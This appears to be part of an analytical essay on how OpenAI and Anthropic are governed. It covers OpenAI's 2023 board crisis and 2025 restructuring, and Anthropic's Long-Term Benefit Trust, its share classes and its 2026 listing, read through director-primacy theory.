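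Microsoft's offer also weakened the board's case for letting the company fail. OpenAI's failure might have served the mission if it had stopped dangerous research. But if the same people were going to continue that research at Microsoft, where the nonprofit had no authority, even a director who cared nothing for investors had a good reason to give in.

The self-perpetuating board kept the legal power to choose its successors, but Microsoft now had considerable influence over the choice. Nadella acknowledged that he and his colleagues discussed 14 people who might join the board if Altman returned. Microsoft's group vetoed at least two of them, and one of the 14 later became a director. Nadella described this input as suggestions.

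Fried and Reiter think the dismissal backfired. Altman stayed, while the researchers reportedly most concerned with safety, including Sutskever and Murati, eventually left. Fried and Reiter doubt that directors who answered to investors would have caused such a crisis. Rosie Campbell, who worked on OpenAI's preparations for AGI, testified that the company told her in 2024 that it was dissolving her team. She had already seen OpenAI become more commercial while she worked there, so the failed dismissal may have hastened a change that was under way.

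### What the board knew

Arrow's case for central authority depends on information reaching the people who decide. OpenAI's outside directors got much of their information from the chief executive they were supposed to supervise. Toner testified that she learned of ChatGPT's release from screenshots on Twitter. She was not surprised, because she was "used to the board not being very informed about things". Zilis said the whole board had expressed extreme concern about the lack of notice. McCauley had joined the board in 2018 believing that its structure would help it resist pressure from investors, but she pointed out that this depended on the company's leaders keeping the directors informed.

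The employees probably knew more than the outside directors about most questions of technology and business. The board may have known more than most employees about Altman's honesty, because it had Sutskever's memo, but it did not use that advantage well. Arrow's central decision-maker need not explain everything to everyone, but that works only when the people affected will carry out the decision anyway. OpenAI's staff could work elsewhere, so the directors needed to persuade them, and a single sentence about candour did not persuade them.

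Better information might have let the directors act earlier, or present a case that some of the 700 employees would have accepted, though it would not have stopped Microsoft from making its offer.

### The structure since October 2025

In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan that would have ended the nonprofit's control and turned the business into a PBC without a profit cap. The plan seems to have been partly a response to the Japanese investor SoftBank, which had made new funding conditional on removing the cap. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise the nonprofit, objected to the loss of control. OpenAI changed the plan in May 2025 and completed the revised restructuring on 28 October.

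The nonprofit is now the OpenAI Foundation, and the business is OpenAI Group PBC. The Foundation initially held 26 percent of the PBC, Microsoft 27 percent, and other investors and staff 47 percent. The Foundation will receive more shares if the company's value rises far enough, but it no longer receives everything above a cap on investors' returns. Schizer testified that the nonprofit had given up significant value without properly assessing what it got in return. OpenAI's lawyer replied that the nonprofit's stake was worth about $200 billion and asked which part of its mission it could not afford.

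The Foundation holds a special class of shares that lets it appoint and remove the PBC's directors regardless of the size of its stake. Only the Foundation can appoint directors. Other shareholders can remove them, but only if holders of two-thirds of the votes outside the Foundation agree, and only up to a third of the board in any 12 months. If votes follow the original stakes, outside shareholders have 74 percent of the votes, and removal requires just over 49 percent. Those other than Microsoft hold 47 percent, so they cannot remove a director without Microsoft. Fried and Reiter think the other shareholders' removal power matters little because the Foundation can replace a removed director with anyone it likes.

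On most matters the PBC's directors must balance profit against other interests, as at any Delaware PBC. On safety and security, under the company's charter they "must solely consider the Mission". Directors who follow this rule do not breach their duties to shareholders, however much it costs. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) also requires the PBC to give the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee an effective right of approval over the PBC's actions on safety. The committee can halt a model's release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it.

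These rules correct some of the weaknesses of 2023. A director who wants to delay a dangerous product now has a clear legal basis to do so, and can halt one release without dismissing anybody. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, may attend all PBC board meetings and must receive the information its directors regularly get, so he would be much less likely to learn of a major release from social media. But this rule does not help him find information that executives withhold from the PBC's board.

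The two boards also overlap heavily. At first every Foundation director except Kolter, including Altman, sat on the PBC's board, so most of the people who decide whether to replace the PBC's directors would be judging themselves. The attorneys general required some separation within a year. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), at least two Foundation directors, including Kolter, must be off the PBC's board by then. In September 2026 the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, a prominent researcher on keeping AI under human control. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI新任董事会高官：人类正在失去对AI系统控制，后果严重* (2026), he joined the Foundation's board and not the company's. That would satisfy Delaware's condition. But California's version calls for a "current" Foundation director in addition to Kolter, which could mean someone who was already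 on the board in October 2025.

Сизов (2026) reports in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* that Christiano is also joining the safety committee. When he was appointed, Christiano said that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. A critic's seat on that committee is a better sign of independence than the formal separation of two boards, although one member cannot outvote the others.

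When the new structure was announced, Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). The dismissal of Altman was arguably an attempt to do so, and its failure supports his doubts about the nonprofit's control. Nothing in the new structure stops employees from leaving together. Fried and Reiter expect the threat of a mass departure to restrain the present directors, especially now that several competitors have caught up with OpenAI and could use the people and projects OpenAI gave up.

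OpenAI still depends on Microsoft, though on different terms. Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's cloud computing, but OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's services, according to Fortune (2025). Microsoft also keeps its rights to the methods OpenAI uses to develop its models until 2030 or the verified arrival of AGI, whichever comes first. Microsoft could therefore still repeat its 2023 offer to OpenAI's staff.

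The attorneys general could support the directors in a way they did not in 2023. Representatives of the Foundation's board must be available to meet California's attorney general twice a year, and the Foundation must give 21 days' notice before consenting to a change of control. But the Foundation's directors can give up the special shares that give them control. If they did, the public would depend on an attorney general who was willing to oppose them and had the staff to do it.

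### The Musk verdict and the planned share listing

Musk asked for hundreds of billions of dollars in damages. He also wanted the court to remove Altman from the board and end OpenAI's for-profit status, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. On 18 May 2026 the jury found that he had sued too late. Its verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed his claims, as KTVU's *Live updates* reported. The jury answered only the questions about time limits, according to The Decoder (2026). The verdict therefore left the new structure in place without deciding whether OpenAI's leaders had wronged the charity. Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. No ruling on an appeal had been reported by early December 2026.

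Three weeks after the verdict, OpenAI confidentially filed draft paperwork for an IPO, but it had not decided on the timing (Axios, *OpenAI files paperwork for an IPO*, 2026). In July it added two bankers to its boards, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, with a listing possible in 2027 (Dina, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, 2026).

Listing OpenAI's shares would make it much easier for shareholders to sue over how the directors balance the company's purposes. At the $852 billion valuation reported during the trial, the minimum holding needed to sue would fall from about $17 billion of shares to $2 million. But a listing would not expose the board to a takeover in the way Bainbridge's theory assumes. Under the present charter, someone who bought every share outside the Foundation could remove a third of the directors each year, though not choose their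 replacements.

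## Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust

Bainbridge expects little from rewriting directors' duties, because directors keep their jobs by pleasing the people who elect them. Anthropic, the developer of the AI model Claude, reached a similar view. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may weigh the long-term benefit of humanity against investors' returns. But Anthropic explained in 2023 that only stockholders can elect, remove or sue directors, which pushes directors towards profit whatever the charter allows. Anthropic therefore created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a stockholder that gains nothing from the company's profits.

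Anthropic's reasoning also addresses a weak point in Bainbridge's hypothetical bargain, which leaves out people who have no contract with the company. Anthropic expected AI to affect such people on an unusual scale and thought the law had not yet adapted. It did not want the Trust to interfere in ordinary commercial decisions. Anthropic intended the arrangement for extreme events, when a company might be tempted to release a model before checking it for catastrophic risks.

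### The 2023 design

The new stockholder is the Long-Term Benefit Trust (the Trust). It is a purpose trust, so its trustees must pursue a stated aim, whereas most trusts benefit particular people. The trustees must balance investors' returns, public benefit and the interests of those affected by the company, as Anthropic's directors must. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, the lawyers who helped to design the Trust, call it a "modest experiment" in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023).

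The Trust has up to five voting trustees, who serve one-year terms and have no financial stake in Anthropic. Anthropic's board picked the first five. Since then, serving trustees have chosen new ones after consulting the company's directors and chief executive. The Trust resembles a nonprofit's self-perpetuating board, except that the trustees do not run anything. They hold Class T stock, which gives them the right to elect and remove some of Anthropic's directors.

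Fried and Reiter found in Anthropic's charter that the Trust's right to elect directors grew in stages. The Trust could at first elect one of five directors. It would elect two once Anthropic had raised $5 billion, or in May 2026 at the latest, and three once the total reached $6 billion, or in May 2027 at the latest. Anthropic soon raised far more than that, including $30 billion in a single round in February 2026. The board later grew to seven, with four seats for the Trust.

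The charter also stopped the company from diluting this majority by adding directors. The board needed the Trust's consent to change size unless the Trust elected at least half of any new directors. If Anthropic added two seats to a board of seven without that consent, for example, the Trust would fill at least one of them and still have at least five of the nine seats.

The trustees cannot veto the company's decisions. The charter entitled them to five days' notice of certain major transactions, and they could use that time to urge their directors to vote against the deal. If the directors refused, the trustees could apparently replace them, though five days is not long to find a new board majority. Fried and Reiter also caution that the trust agreement, which they had not seen, might restrict removals.

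The trustees should at least be better informed than OpenAI's outside directors were in 2023. According to Morley and colleagues, the trustees can request any information reasonably appropriate to the Trust's purpose. Anthropic may refuse some requests, for instance to protect customers' confidential information. The right to request information is most useful when the trustees already suspect that something is wrong.

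### The stockholder override

The 2023 design also allowed a large enough majority of stockholders to change the Trust without the trustees' consent. Its designers call this override a "failsafe", and Fried and Reiter call it a "kill switch". Anthropic did not publish the size of the required majority but said it would rise as the Trust gained power.

The designers wanted a Trust that nobody could easily evade when the stakes were high, but they also thought that something so new is rarely right the first time. As a compromise, they let stockholders correct mistakes early and made this harder later. This override also reassured investors, who were putting money into a company whose board they would not control.

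Fried and Reiter think the override makes a crisis like those at Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI much less likely, because trustees and directors who know that stockholders can remove them will avoid provoking nearly all the stockholders at once. They also don't expect investors to use the override when humanity is really at risk. They argue that most investors would not want to, and that others would fear public criticism or government intervention.

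This is plausible in an obvious emergency, but a trustee who wants to delay a model will usually be acting on disputed evidence, while the cost of the delay is plain. Investors may sincerely believe a costly precaution is unreasonable, and the override would then discourage some of the caution the Trust exists to encourage. Fried and Reiter accept part of this point, saying the override makes the trustees more likely to do too little.

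### Five classes of stock

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, after an offering that raised a record $81.3 billion, as CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reported. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the preliminary prospectus it filed on 26 October, had set out a new division of votes, which the company could still amend before the listing.

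| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| T (one share) | The Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | None |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters, including the election of the other directors | None |
| A | Public investors, the co-founders and others | One vote per share, but never more than 49.9 percent in total | Full |
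| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires a vote | Same as Class A |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | None |

Class T and Class F votes are counted separately because the Trust has no vote on general matters and the co-founders have no vote on the directors the Trust elects.

The co-founders, unlike the trustees, have a great deal of money at stake. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that each owns about 240 million Class A shares, roughly 1.4 percent of the company. Each stake would be worth about $21 billion at the $1.5 trillion valuation expected before the listing. Each co-founder has pledged to give away 80 percent, which would leave about $4 billion. They can give away nearly all their shares and still keep their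 say over the Class F vote.

### Who can outvote whom

Before the listing, the charter provided for seven directors, four of them elected by the Trust. If the board stays at seven, stockholders voting generally will elect the other three.

Suppose every Class A holder wants to replace one of those three directors, and the co-founders want to keep him. Out of every 1,000 votes, the Class F share has 501 and the Class A shares together have 499, so the director stays. Selling more Class A shares would not change this, because the same 499 votes would be spread over more shares. Public investors have even fewer than 499 votes, since the co-founders also own Class A shares. Anthropic warned buyers that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any such vote.

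Public investors could still elect their candidate if the co-founders disagreed. At least four of the seven co-founders must agree on how to vote the Class F share. If they cannot, its votes follow the split among Class A holders, so a candidate with 60 percent of the Class A vote would also receive 60 percent of the Class F vote and win.

The co-founders cannot remove the Trust's four directors, and the Trust cannot remove the other three. The board would therefore have to settle any dispute between the two groups, and the Trust's directors would win by four votes to three if they voted together. They could dismiss Dario Amodei, a co-founder, as chief executive, but if he held one of the other three seats, he would remain a director for as long as the co-founders supported him. OpenAI's board, by contrast, removed Altman as chief executive and as a director at the same time.

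The Trust's majority also depends on the trustees filling the board seats they control. Jay Kreps, one of the Trust's directors, resigned in May 2026, and the trustees had not replaced him by early October, according to the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*. That left three directors on each side. Under the charter at the time, the chief executive could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest, so the Trust's directors could lose a vote to the other three while the seat was empty.

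The six directors at that point were Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela Amodei, who is Anthropic's president and chairs the board, the investor Yasmin Razavi, Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, Novartis chief executive Vas Narasimhan, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Sources disagree about who elected Daniela Amodei and Liddell. Fried and Reiter's list, from April 2026, gives her a Trust seat and him one elected by common stockholders, while loops has them the other way round, partly by process of elimination. If the Trust did elect the company's president, it would have only three directors from outside management even with all its seats full.

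The trustees have changed even more. Of the original five, only the chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, remained in October 2026. He served with Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, who joined in June, and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs, who joined in October. One seat was empty. Paul Christiano, an original trustee, is now on the OpenAI Foundation's board, and nobody with a comparable record in AI safety research has replaced him. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) calls the Trust "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

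The Class F share disappears once fewer than three co-founders have remained at the company for 90 days. Class A holders would then elect the directors the Trust does not elect. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) explains that they could not replace these directors all at once, because the board would split into three groups serving staggered three-year terms. Someone who bought every Class A share would eventually control three of the seven seats, and the Trust would keep the other four because Class T stock does not expire.

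### Who can now overrule the Trust

Mowshowitz reads the October filing as allowing the co-founders to overrule the Trust if the employees join them. This would explain why employees hold a class of stock that gives them no money and few votes. In September, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) reported that employees' stock would break ties on some corporate issues.

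The vote needed to override the Trust remains uncertain. In 2023 it was a supermajority of undisclosed size, and the listing may have changed it. If the rule still counts general votes, the Class F share has changed who can override the Trust. Public investors hold less than half of those votes, so they cannot reach a majority without the co-founders. With 50.1 percent, the co-founders can block an override alone but would need other shareholders' votes to pass one.

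Fried and Reiter had predicted the opposite in May 2026. They thought a stock market listing would probably dilute the co-founders and make it harder for them to stop other investors from ending the Trust. Their defence of the override is also harder to apply now. They valued it as protection for investors against reckless trustees, but it now needs the co-founders' support, so it protects investors only when the co-founders agree with them.

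Sharing the power with employees limits the co-founders' control, though it may not make the company more cautious. OpenAI's staff, many of whom owned equity, had to threaten to leave to defeat their board in 2023. If Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic's staff could help overrule the Trust by voting.

### Whether the Trust is powerless

In *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* (2024), the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman pointed out that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the Trust. Anthropic had not published the details, he noted, and had not shown publicly that the Trust could do anything stockholders disliked.

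On 7 October 2026 the trust agreement was still unpublished, as was a voting agreement that might bind the Trust in its choice of directors. loops found nothing in the company's charter that would let other stockholders override the Trust, and concluded that any such power must be in the trust agreement. Converting the Class T stock into ordinary shares required the Trust's consent. Someone who read only the charter could therefore have thought the Trust much safer from being overridden than it was.

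The October prospectus confirms the Trust's right to elect a majority of the board, which resolves some of the uncertainty. The concern about an override now mainly involves the co-founders and employees.

"Powerless" seems too strong in any case. A power that others can cancel still matters if cancelling it is difficult and embarrassing. The trustees can put four people on a seven-member board without asking permission, and those directors can act before anyone organises a vote against them. Under an earlier charter rule, decisions on matters listed in a private agreement with investors could require the approval of either 61 percent of the directors or a director chosen by preferred stockholders. That limited what the trustees' four directors could do, since they make up only 57 percent of the board. According to loops, that rule was no longer in the charter by October, though the private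 agreement may still have given investors some powers.

The best evidence would be a case in which the Trust or its directors changed one of Anthropic's decisions. Fried and Reiter's account of the company contains no such case, and the best-documented uses of the Trust's power are appointments, such as Narasimhan's in April 2026. In February 2026 Anthropic relaxed a commitment to pause work on models that it could classify as dangerous, saying it would no longer pause if a competitor had released a comparable or better model. By then the Trust had the right to elect a majority of the board. The trustees may have agreed with the change, or been unable or unwilling to resist it.

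Quiet influence by the trustees would leave little trace. For example, directors may drop a plan because they expect the trustees to object. Anthropic has also avoided a public crisis like OpenAI's. Fried and Reiter offer several possible explanations, including the override, the company's youth and the people involved, but say they do not know which is right.

### Where final authority lies

Much of this structure would suit Bainbridge. The board keeps its legal authority to manage the company, and the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy, according to the filing cited in Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026). A hedge fund cannot buy enough shares to dictate to the directors, who may also turn down a high takeover offer. Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis told ABC News in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*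 (2026) that Twitter's directors could not have refused Elon Musk's high bid without breaching their duties, even if they had thought him the wrong owner. A PBC's charter is meant to avoid that situation.

Anthropic is also a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules because the Trust elects most of its board. Such companies don't need a nominating committee of independent directors, and Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on that committee. Bainbridge excludes companies with a dominant shareholder from his theory, so Anthropic appears to fall outside it.

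The Trust differs from most dominant shareholders, however, because it receives no dividends and would get nothing if the company were sold. A controlling owner usually wants money, and may take it at the other shareholders' expense. The Trust's role is closer to the one Bainbridge gives shareholders' votes, a last resort for holding directors accountable, except that the Trust holds them accountable for more than profit. The trustees also avoid the apathy of small shareholders, because there are only five of them and choosing directors is their job.

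Arrow's reasoning about review implies that whether the Trust has taken over the board's authority depends on how often the trustees intervene. Their publicly known conduct suggests that they mostly leave the board to govern.

The co-founders' position is harder to reconcile with director primacy. Dario and Daniela Amodei run the company under the board's supervision, yet they and the other co-founders control the election of every director the Trust does not choose. If they can also overrule the Trust with the employees' help, a group led by the executives has final authority in a serious enough conflict. Bainbridge wants the board to be able to dismiss such executives, but Anthropic's board can do so only while the Trust's directors stay united and the co-founders fail to win the employees' support.
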